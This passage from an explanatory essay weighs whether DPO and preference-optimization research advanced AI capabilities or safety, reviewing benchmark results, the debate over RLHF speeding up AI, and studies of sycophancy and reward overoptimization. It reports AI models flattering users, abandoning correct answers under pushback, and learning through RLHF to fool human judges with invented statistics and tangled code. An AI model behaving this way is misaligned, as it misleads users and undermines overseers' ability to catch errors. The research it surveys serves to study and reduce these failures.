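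On harder maths, reinforcement learning raised scores more than DPO did. After fine-tuning, Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B scored 8.2 on AIME 2025, an American competition for school students. DPO raised the score to 23.3, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 57.9.

The gains in maths are surprising because DPO made Llama 3 8B Instruct much worse at GSM8K's school-level word problems in the SimPO experiments. Tülu 3 8B rose from 76.2 to 84.3 on the same test. The starting models and settings differed, but so did the preference pairs. Meng and colleagues used prompts from UltraFeedback, while Lambert and colleagues used a much larger pool that included tens of thousands of maths prompts. This fits the critics' argument that preference optimization often trains competence, at least when the pairs reward it.

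The same runs would do badly on the differential-progress test. The average score on six safety tests fell during DPO at every size of Tülu 3, from 93.1 to 87.2 for the smallest model, from 94.4 to 89.0 for the middle one and from 87.7 to 85.5 for the largest, even though about 15% of the prompts in the DPO pool concerned safety or requests that a model should decline. Olmo 3's safety scores rose slightly in three models and fell by about three points in Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B.

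### New skills or better use of old ones?

Ettinger and colleagues openly used DPO to improve capabilities. They say that earlier work treated preference training mainly as a way to align models with human values, and that their own version "drives capability gains beyond what SFT alone can provide" (SFT is supervised fine-tuning).

To train the Olmo 3 Think models, the researchers took 200,000 prompts and had two of Alibaba's Qwen models answer each one. They used the answer from the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, as the chosen one and the answer from the smaller, with 0.6 billion, as the rejected one. No judge compared the answers. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 Think further on the larger model's answers made it worse, so it had apparently learned about as much as it could by imitating them. But DPO improved it when the researchers paired the same kind of answer with a much worse one. They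 call this delta learning, because the difference between the answers matters more than the quality of either.

This suggests that preference optimization can do something that imitation can't, but not necessarily that it teaches new skills. A standard way to check is to let the model try each problem several times and count it as solved if any attempt is right. If the model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $K$ attempts is

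$$\text{pass@}K = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

Suppose the model's chance $p$ of succeeding on a single attempt is 0.1. It then has a 97% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. If training raises $p$ to 0.5, the single-attempt score rises fivefold, while the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts rises only to nearly 100%. Training that only made the model more reliable would therefore tend to improve its single-attempt score much more than its score over many attempts.

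Ettinger and colleagues found that the Think models did better on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems after DPO, even when allowed 32 attempts at each problem. This is decent evidence that DPO extended the range of problems the models could realistically solve. It doesn't quite prove that they learned anything new, because DPO might have made rare successes common. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has only a 3% chance of solving it within 32.

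The Instruct models' gains look more like better use of existing ability. The institute made Olmo 3 Instruct by further training the fine-tuned Think model to answer without long reasoning. At 7 billion parameters, the Think model scored 57.6 on AIME 2025 before this extra fine-tuning, and the resulting Instruct model scored 7.2. DPO then raised the score to 20.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 32.5. Some of DPO's improvement may therefore have come from recovering an ability the model had shown earlier, when it could reason at length.

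Scores on PopQA, a test of factual recall, support the same conclusion. In all four Olmo 3 models, they rose by about four or five points during DPO, then fell by 1 to 6.6 points during reinforcement learning. It is more likely that training changed how readily the models attempted an answer than that they learned facts in one stage and forgot them in the next. Tülu 3's scores on the same test stayed flat or fell slightly during DPO, and Feuer and colleagues found small losses of world knowledge in their DPO runs.

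Lambert, who worked on both projects, thinks DPO works well in "distillation-heavy recipes", where much of the training data comes from other companies' models, but may help less in recipes that rely less on such data. This is a reason not to generalize too much from Olmo 3.

### How much did the choice of loss matter?

Stage-by-stage scores combine the effect of the loss with the effect of new data. To judge the many university papers that changed only the loss, one needs experiments that keep the data fixed. Lambert and colleagues ran one while developing Tülu 3. They started from the same early fine-tuned model each time, trained on UltraFeedback, and averaged the results over a range of benchmarks:

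| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference optimization | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 and 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 and 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Length-normalized DPO keeps DPO's reference model but divides the log-probabilities by the length of the answer, an idea Lambert and colleagues took from the SimPO paper. It was the only method that beat the starting model, though it also had the most chances to do so. The best run made one pass through the training data and scored 57.3. With three passes and otherwise identical settings, the score was 53.4, a bigger drop than the difference between the best length-normalized run and ordinary DPO.

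SimPO beat DPO in every setting on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard in its own paper, yet here it made the model worse on average. Two settings are too few to establish that SimPO is a poor method, but they show that a university group's three-point win over DPO may not hold when the benchmarks, starting model and tuning change.

More recent results for a DPO variant show how much settings can matter. In *GroupDPO* (2026), researchers trained the fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct 7B with a method that compares several answers at a time. In one run, the model's average on six maths tests was 38.2 after 200 training steps and zero at the end. When they added a term that keeps the chosen answers probable, the final average was between 46.5 and 50.4, depending on β. The failed run is an extreme case, but a new loss can easily look much better than an old one with bad settings.

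The comparison between DPO and PPO is the most relevant to companies, which could already afford PPO. Lambert and colleagues ran a second, more thorough comparison later in development. They trained a reward model on their DPO preference pairs and ran PPO on the same prompts, trying several strengths of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. PPO's average stayed slightly below DPO's. PPO also took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time.

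That comparison slightly favours DPO because the researchers trained the reward model only once and never tuned it. They say more work might well have improved PPO. The original DPO paper found a modest advantage for DPO, but reinforcement learning has done slightly better in several other comparisons. DPO seems to give similar quality for much less money in a modest project, while a well-funded company can probably do a little better with reinforcement learning.

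These experiments fit Lambert's judgement that the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data, and that DPO leads to a solid model rather than the best one. The effect of the base model and fine-tuning data is clearest across model generations. Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B scored 74.4 on MATH before its DPO stage, while the finished OLMo 2 Instruct 32B, the institute's previous model of that size, scored 49.2. The evidence on preference data is weaker. Switching from UltraFeedback to the institute's best mixture of pairs improved the average by 1.8 points for Tülu 3 8B and 3.3 for 70B, no larger than some of the differences between loss functions.

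If Lambert is roughly right, most papers that changed only the loss did little for capabilities. A company that already tunes its training carefully would gain little or nothing from one more variant. This weakens the charge that these papers were harmful, but also makes them less valuable as engineering. The stronger case for calling the literature capabilities research rests on a few contributions, including DPO itself, UltraFeedback and delta learning, which helped people without a large company's resources train much more useful models.

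### Did RLHF bring powerful AI sooner?

Research could matter more through its effect on the whole field. People debated this effect for RLHF before DPO existed, most thoroughly in the discussion under Christiano's 2023 defence of his work. In that defence, he estimated the harm from his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020. He made what he called a wild guess that it put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He thought it had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

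Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish, thought this left out the most important effect. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than two months earlier, and Google and Microsoft seemed to be starting a race. Habryka attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference from GPT-3, and compared ChatGPT's effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He also doubted that someone else would soon have done the same, because GPT-3 had been around for some time and the only other company he knew of with an RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

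Christiano replied that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He had seen only modest differences between the two versions OpenAI had released of its previous model, one trained with supervised fine-tuning and a later one with RLHF. He thought ChatGPT took off because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users, made it easy to try, and released it when most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He thought they would have found out anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

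Christiano also thought RLHF was coming regardless. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, who specialized in reinforcement learning, would have moved to language models after GPT-3's success anyway. He thought companies would most likely have gone without RLHF only if some cruder method had worked just as well. Another commenter objected that if others would have done the work anyway, its benefits for safety weren't due to Christiano either. Christiano replied that doing something earlier or in a better way still matters, but this reasoning has to apply to harm as well as benefit.

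Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the $10 billion than they first seemed to. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, including spending inside large technology companies, and put the total for 2023 at $200–500 billion. An extra $10 billion would be 2–5% of that, which Christiano said he could probably accept. Christiano guessed that an increase of this size would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was closer to 8–16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly toward building AGI and saw some chance of a much larger effect on the race between companies.

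Their remaining disagreement was mainly about how good a ChatGPT without RLHF would have been, how soon others would have adopted the method, and how much a surge of interest speeds up research. They had direct evidence only on the first question, and it was weak. In February 2023 Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which threatened and insulted some users. Habryka relied on an outside guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and took its behaviour as a sign that supervised training did not give a viable product. One reply was that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because even older models without RLHF repeated themselves less.

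Another commenter suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only slightly but prevent many bad ones. If companies hold back chatbots mainly because they fear embarrassing answers, preventing those answers could still decide whether they launch a product. Safety would then be hard to separate from capabilities, because the same training would make a chatbot less offensive and speed up its release.

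The Tülu 3 results provide a little support for Habryka. After the models had been fine-tuned by imitation on more than 900,000 prompts, preference optimization still raised their scores from an LLM judge on AlpacaEval 2 by 19 to 23 points. But style strongly affects those scores, and Christiano's claim was about public excitement. People who had never talked to a capable chatbot might have been nearly as impressed by a less polished one.

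### What carries over to university DPO work?

Nobody in the discussion was talking about DPO, so applying these arguments to it is an inference. The most dramatic mechanism was the surprise ChatGPT caused, which a better loss for a 7-billion-parameter model could not repeat. When the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, the public had already discovered ChatGPT, large companies were already competing, and RLHF was known to work.

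Individual variants were also easy to replace, because other groups had several that performed about as well on the usual benchmarks. Christiano thought that years of work near the start of RLHF had brought AI forward by a few days. If that is roughly right, a typical loss-only paper brought it forward by far less than a day. Habryka's larger estimates wouldn't change this much, because they were for ChatGPT as a whole.

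The concern about speeding up AI is harder to dismiss for DPO itself, because DPO made preference optimization affordable for many more people. Habryka worried most that ChatGPT would lead more organisations to try to build powerful AI, which he thought would make caution and regulation harder. A cheap method that works on openly available models could plausibly have the same effect. Still, the cost of preference optimization was rarely what kept small groups from the frontier. Building Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on up to 1,024 H100 processors, and about 47 of those days went to the base model. Ettinger and colleagues put the price at $2.75 million, and DPO was only one part of the nine days of post-training.

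These projects also relied on companies' models for much of their own models' ability. UltraFeedback used GPT-4's grades, Tülu 3 used GPT-4o as its judge, and Olmo 3 Think was trained on Qwen's answers. Such training can help an open model catch up with the companies' models, and perhaps pass them on some tasks, but it gives the companies little that they don't already have. University DPO work therefore seems more likely to have spread existing capabilities than to have advanced the most capable models.

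### Did frontier laboratories adopt it?

This conclusion would need revising if the leading laboratories relied on methods from university papers. Some large companies, including Meta and Nvidia, used DPO or a variant of it for open models. Developers also adopted at least one idea from a later variant, SimPO's length normalization, which was used in the final Tülu 3 models and by Liquid AI. So a paper that only proposes a new loss can influence practice, even when people adopt just one part of it.

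None of this shows how much the companies gained. Meta could have used PPO instead, and the Tülu 3 comparison suggests the results would have been similar in quality but cost more. The saving was probably small compared with the cost of training the base model.

There is too little public evidence to tell whether this research made AI at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google more capable, or brought it sooner. Lambert could only hypothesize about why DPO comes up so little at the frontier. One of these companies could have adopted a university group's loss function, or its way of choosing preference pairs, without outsiders knowing.

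## What did it find out about sycophancy?

Research on preference training could have shown how that training goes wrong, even if most new loss functions changed little. Defenders cite sycophancy as an example, meaning a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate. A sycophantic model might praise a bad business plan, or drop a correct answer because the user doubts it. Researchers have learned a good deal about sycophancy, some of it clearly relevant to safety, but rather little of it came from people who develop DPO methods.

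### How a small bias grows

When someone has got a fact wrong, a rater may have to choose between a reply that corrects the mistake and one that warmly agrees. The rater may choose the agreeable reply because it seems kinder, or because they believe the same falsehood. The preference pair records only which reply the rater chose, so the model learns from it as if that reply were better.

Suppose that agreeing answers win 55% of pairs in which the two answers are otherwise equally good. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, agreement is then worth a reward of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. RLHF and DPO have the same theoretical optimum, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the model agreed with a share $p$ of such users before training, its share $p'$ afterwards is given by

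$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ = 1, a model that used to agree half the time agrees 55% of the time, matching the raters. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of 7.4 and the model agrees 88% of the time. A model that used to agree with only 1% of mistaken users would still agree with only 7%, so the bias has the largest effect where the model was already inconsistent. These figures are for the optimum, which real training runs only approximate.

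Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), at Harvard and Boston University, worked out the general case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They found that agreement can be favored over correction in most comparisons and still have negative log-odds of winning on average. For example, nine of a model's ten agreeing answers might each beat the correction 55% of the time, while the tenth, an obvious blunder, beats it only 5% of the time. The average log-odds are then (9 × 0.20 − 2.94)/10 = −0.11, so gentle training would make the model less sycophantic.

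The researchers also tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer, and had a model write 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting them for each question. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large batches increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy overall, depending on the mix of prompts.

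### What raters and reward models prefer

The main evidence that people's choices contain this bias came from a company, Anthropic. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) first showed that sycophancy was widespread in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Everyone who wrote the paper was at Anthropic when it came out, although Sharma was also at Oxford and two others had done their part of the work elsewhere. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could lower Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%.

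The researchers then looked for the cause in the helpfulness half of Anthropic's HH dataset. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 preference pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and a logistic regression estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. A single feature shifted the chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, so the 55% in the worked example is realistic. Truthfulness also helped an answer to win. (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, who trained on the same dataset, suspected that a learned habit of agreeing explained why their models endorsed more stereotypes.)

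In another experiment, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored competing answers to users who had stated one of 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because the researchers had generated 4,096 sycophantic answers to each misconception and kept the one that a similar reward model scored highest. Crowd workers also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions.

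The effect of training was less clear. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased. The model was also already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

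Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied a related and perhaps more worrying failure. Six of the nine authors listed only universities (Tsinghua, Berkeley, New York and George Washington), and the other three listed Anthropic. They used PPO to train one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after training. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

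| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at either task but got better at seeming right, by inventing statistics, arguing more consistently for the wrong choice, or writing tangled programs that passed the quick tests the students tried. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved and misled people much less, so the flawed reward seems to have been the cause.

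The models in this study again learned to win approval rather than to be right, and the people whose approval they won were the ones supposed to catch mistakes. This isn't quite sycophancy, because the judges had expressed no opinion for the models to echo. The study easily passes the failure test. It deals with a way human oversight could break down, and it shows this happening with ordinary rewards that nobody had designed to produce deception. One of those rewards came from Chatbot Arena votes, which the DPO literature treats as a measure of quality.

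### Measuring finished models

In *SycEval*, Stanford researchers Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial assistants for sycophancy. They asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputed the answers. They recorded sycophantic behaviour in 58% of cases, but this includes the 43.5% of cases in which the objection led the model from a wrong answer to a right one. In about 15% of cases, the model gave up a correct answer. Rebuttals containing a citation were the most effective at producing this harmful form of sycophancy.

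*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) traced most of one reported effect to whether the user's objection in the test's templates named a particular answer. Models had seemed more sycophantic when the user objected in advance than when the user objected during the conversation. The models in this audit still gave in at every strength of rebuttal.

Many requests for advice have no correct answer, so sycophancy in the replies can't be measured by whether a model abandons one. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford therefore built a test called ELEPHANT, which measures how much a model protects the user's self-image. They gave eight models 3,027 requests for personal advice and compared the replies with ones people had written. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases, compared with 22% for people. They accepted the user's framing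 of the problem 90% of the time, compared with 60% for people.

Cheng and colleagues also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In one, the writer had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. Reddit users blamed the writer, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". Across the models, the responses approved of 42% of the behaviour that Reddit users condemned. Reddit users' judgments may be harsher than the advice most people would want. Cheng and colleagues also didn't treat the human replies to the advice questions as correct answers.

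They examined preference datasets used in the DPO literature, including UltraFeedback, and found that the chosen answers tended to be more validating than the rejected ones. GPT-4 graded UltraFeedback's answers, so this bias can arise without human raters who enjoy flattery.

Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic model in the ELEPHANT study, but a Gemini model was the most sycophantic in SycEval. A model that keeps its answer to an arithmetic problem when users object may still tell them that they were right to quarrel with a relative. So the finding by Ren and colleagues that more capable models were more sycophantic may hold for some kinds of sycophancy and not others.

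### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

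OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. KTO, a DPO variant, learns from the same kind of labels, but OpenAI used reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the users' clicks probably made the problem worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment, and other changes, such as those to memory, may also have contributed. The episode is still good evidence that rewarding users' immediate approval can contribute to a failure in a real product.

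OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the sycophantic update, which should interest anyone who relies on win rates. The update did well on automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy and decided to trust the favourable numbers. By Sunday the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation) that night and began restoring the previous model on Monday.

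University research had anticipated parts of this. Wen and colleagues had shown that people's approval can rise while answers get no better, and the first version of *SycEval*, from February 2025, had already reported sycophancy in ChatGPT-4o. But Anthropic had given the clearest warning about preference data. Nobody had predicted that this particular mix of rewards would make the model more sycophantic, though OpenAI already knew about the risk, since its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

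OpenAI lacked a sycophancy test that could block the launch. It could have adapted one from the evaluation data that Sharma and colleagues had published in 2023. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for delaying a launch. It cited no outside research in its account. University tests may have shaped the ones it adopted, but its immediate fix was to change the model's instructions and restore an older version. The rollback's influence on research is easier to trace, because Cheng and colleagues cite it as a reason for building ELEPHANT.

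### Is preference training to blame?

The usual explanation for sycophancy, that preference training causes it, turned out to be too simple. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues at Duke and Yale tested it on three small models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. The researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer, how often it sided with the user's opinions (with 50 as a neutral score), and how much it flattered people who asked for advice.

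The scores below are percentages, listed in order for the base model, after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO or a variant of it, and at release. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Model | Abandons correct answers | Sides with opinions | Flatters in advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 3 3B | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 → 42.6 | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 → 91.7 | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 → 74.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 → 67.9 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 → 93.5 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 → 86.8 |
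| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 → 45.7 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 → 93.5 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 → 74.0 |

Preference optimization raised the flattery score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it in another four. The base models already scored between 41 and 53, and nearly all of the rise from there came by the end of supervised fine-tuning. The largest increase after that stage came from Olmo 3's final reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that can be checked rather than answers people prefer.

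The researchers also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity associated with agreeing with the user, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Chosen answers scored higher than rejected ones in all three models' preference data, as the usual explanation would predict. But the fine-tuning data scored about as high on average and contained 7 to 43 times as many examples.

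This doesn't rule out preference training as a cause of sycophancy. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, much of the fine-tuning data came from companies' preference-trained models, so the small models may have picked up the effects of that training by imitation. Tülu 3's preference pairs also came from GPT-4o's judgements, which may differ from ordinary users' choices. The study is good evidence that the DPO stage isn't the main source of sycophancy in small open models, but it can't establish what caused sycophancy in ChatGPT.

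Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion from 741 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of 30 models. They gave each checkpoint a short moral story, such as one about someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They supplied the model's first verdict, had the user disagree, and measured how far its judgment then moved. Most models already yielded to the user before post-training, which raised the average shift in some cases and lowered it in others.

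Post-training had a stronger effect on which questions a model gave way on. After accounting for how models answered without pressure, Huang and Cai used Tülu 3 8B's own DPO checkpoint to predict which questions the released model would give way on, and this removed 85% of the remaining error. Predicting from a differently trained model with the same base removed at most 19%. The gap is partly expected, because the DPO checkpoint comes just before the final model. In Olmo 3's Think version, fine-tuning had already set most of the pattern, while in the Instruct version DPO added a lot. A developer who checks only the average could therefore miss that DPO had moved sycophancy from one set of questions to another.

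### Can DPO reduce sycophancy?

The mechanism that amplifies a bias toward agreement can also reduce it. Developers can build preference pairs in which the chosen answer corrects a mistaken user and the rejected one agrees. In the worked example, if corrections won 55% of the pairs instead, a model that had agreed half the time would agree 12% of the time. The dataset would also need examples in which the user is right, or the model might learn to contradict everyone.

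*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) applies preference optimization to the kind of sycophancy that ELEPHANT measures. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) concerns the possibility that a model learns sycophantic agreement from preference pairs that look neutral. If this is common, removing flattering answers from a dataset won't be enough to prevent it.

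Other remedies don't change the DPO loss. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) lists several, including fine-tuning selected parts of a model, adding training examples, and penalizing answers when a simple detector finds signs of sycophancy in the model's internal activity. Shapira and colleagues proved that, under idealized assumptions, subtracting a suitable penalty from the reward for agreeing with false beliefs is the smallest change that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the worked example, the penalty would be 0.20, which exactly cancels the advantage of agreeing. This correction requires a reliable detector of agreement, though, and a model in training might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The researchers left it to others to test whether the correction preserves more of the benefits of preference training than cruder penalties do.

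### Who deserves the credit?

Anthropic researchers found the central result on preference data, and OpenAI described the public failure. University researchers led the work on misleading human judges, built SycEval and ELEPHANT, explained mathematically how sycophancy is amplified, and traced it through training. This academic contribution is substantial, and it would be hard to defend a definition of safety research that excluded all of it.

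However, very little of this work came from efforts to improve DPO. Wen and colleagues used PPO, the Stanford groups tested finished models, and Shapira and colleagues analysed RLHF. Only the recent remedies clearly count as developing preference optimization methods. The defence is therefore fairly strong for research on what preference training does to models, but weak for the many papers that proposed a new loss and reported a higher win rate.

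DPO developers contributed indirectly. Yang and colleagues could compare training stages only because the teams behind SmolLM 3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 had released their intermediate models and most of their training data. Groups that proposed new losses could have measured sycophancy themselves, since the Anthropic test was free to use from October 2023. The SimPO paper, published in 2024, did not test for it.

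## What did it find out about overoptimization?

Sycophancy is one case of a more general problem. Preference optimization trains a model on a stand-in for quality, such as a reward model's score, and the score can keep rising after the answers have stopped improving. Overoptimization means training so hard on the stand-in that true quality falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. OpenAI published the founding result, but some of the main follow-up work came from people who had developed DPO, unlike the main work on sycophancy.

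### How true quality rises and falls

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They fitted smaller reward models to those labels, trained a language model to score well on the smaller models, and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

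Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

Here $R$ is the gain in true reward over the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$, and $d$ measures how far training has moved the model from it. The constant $a$ sets the early rate of improvement, and $b$ sets how quickly the improvement wears off.

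Suppose $a$ = 1 and $b$ = 0.4. Gao and colleagues found that the smaller model's score, the proxy, eventually grew roughly in line with $d$, so suppose also that it rises by 1 for each unit of $d$:

| Distance $d$ | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 12.0 | 0.07 |

The peak is where the slope, $a - b\log d - b$, equals zero, which is at $d = e^{a/b-1} = e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. By a distance of 12 the model is hardly better than before training, although a developer who watched only the proxy would have seen steady progress.

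Larger reward models helped because they lowered $b$. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example would move the peak out to 10.3 and raise the best true reward from 1.8 to 3.1. More preference data helped too, but the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model did little more than stop training early. At any given distance, the true reward was the same with or without it. (Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.)

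They found a similar curve, $d(a - bd)$, for best-of-$n$ sampling, where the model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. They chose that formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of people, so their setup leaves out the gap between what people choose and what they want. The models that Wen and colleagues trained came to mislead their judges because of that gap. The models in Gao and colleagues' study were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they caution that their law may not hold for models that can.

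### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimization also occurs in DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. They worked at Stanford, the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the University of Texas at Austin, and two of them had also co-written the original DPO paper.

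The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a method closely related to DPO. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each combination of model size and method. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human ones.

For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. When a low $\beta$ let the models move far, they were often at their best after seeing only 25% of the data, and more training made them worse. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately. IPO was the least affected, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline. IPO was designed to reduce this problem, so this is one case where changing the loss helped with a recognized failure.

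Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about as well, so the experiment is better evidence that win rates rise and then fall than it is for the exact formula.

A developer can't easily detect overoptimization from the training statistics. DPO's implicit reward can be more accurate at telling chosen answers from rejected ones without the model writing better summaries. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between summary quality and either this accuracy or the loss.

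Their explanation is that preference pairs cover a tiny fraction of all possible answers, and the loss does little to constrain the rest. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reference model gives A and B equal probability. The data contains only two pairs, in which one annotator chose A over B and another chose B over A. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever the trained model also gives A and B equal probability. The model could give each 50%, but it could also give each 1% and leave 98% for C, which appears in neither pair.

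In a toy experiment with a small network and a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences not in the data. The rejected sequence became less probable, but so did the chosen one, which is called likelihood displacement. In the Reddit runs, summaries at first improved alongside some displacement, and their quality dropped only when displacement went further. A drop in the chosen answer's probability is therefore not always a bad sign.

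The researchers saw similar trends with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and on Anthropic's HH dataset, but they lacked the computing power to test larger models. The study doesn't show how severe the problem is in a model of 70 billion parameters or more.

### Longer answers

Overoptimization is easiest to see in the length of answers. In the HH dataset, the chosen answers are on average only 5% longer than the rejected ones, and in the Reddit summaries 8% longer. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on each dataset with ordinary DPO, which made its answers about twice as long. On HH, most of the lengthening happened within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate peaked at the same point, and the answers then kept getting longer without getting better.

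The Stanford group then examined DPO's implicit reward. The reward was only weakly related to length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on answers written by the trained model. DPO had turned a slight preference for longer answers into a strong one outside the range of its training data, which fits the explanation above. At the time, nine of the top ten models on a popular leaderboard for open models had used DPO, so Park and colleagues suspected that the problem was widespread.

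Singhal, Xu and colleagues had already estimated how much of the apparent improvement from PPO was due to length in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets and compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Any gain in reward that disappeared in this comparison was due to longer answers. They also ran PPO without a learned reward model, rewarding answers only for being close to a target length.

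| Dataset | Share of reward gain due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length reward |
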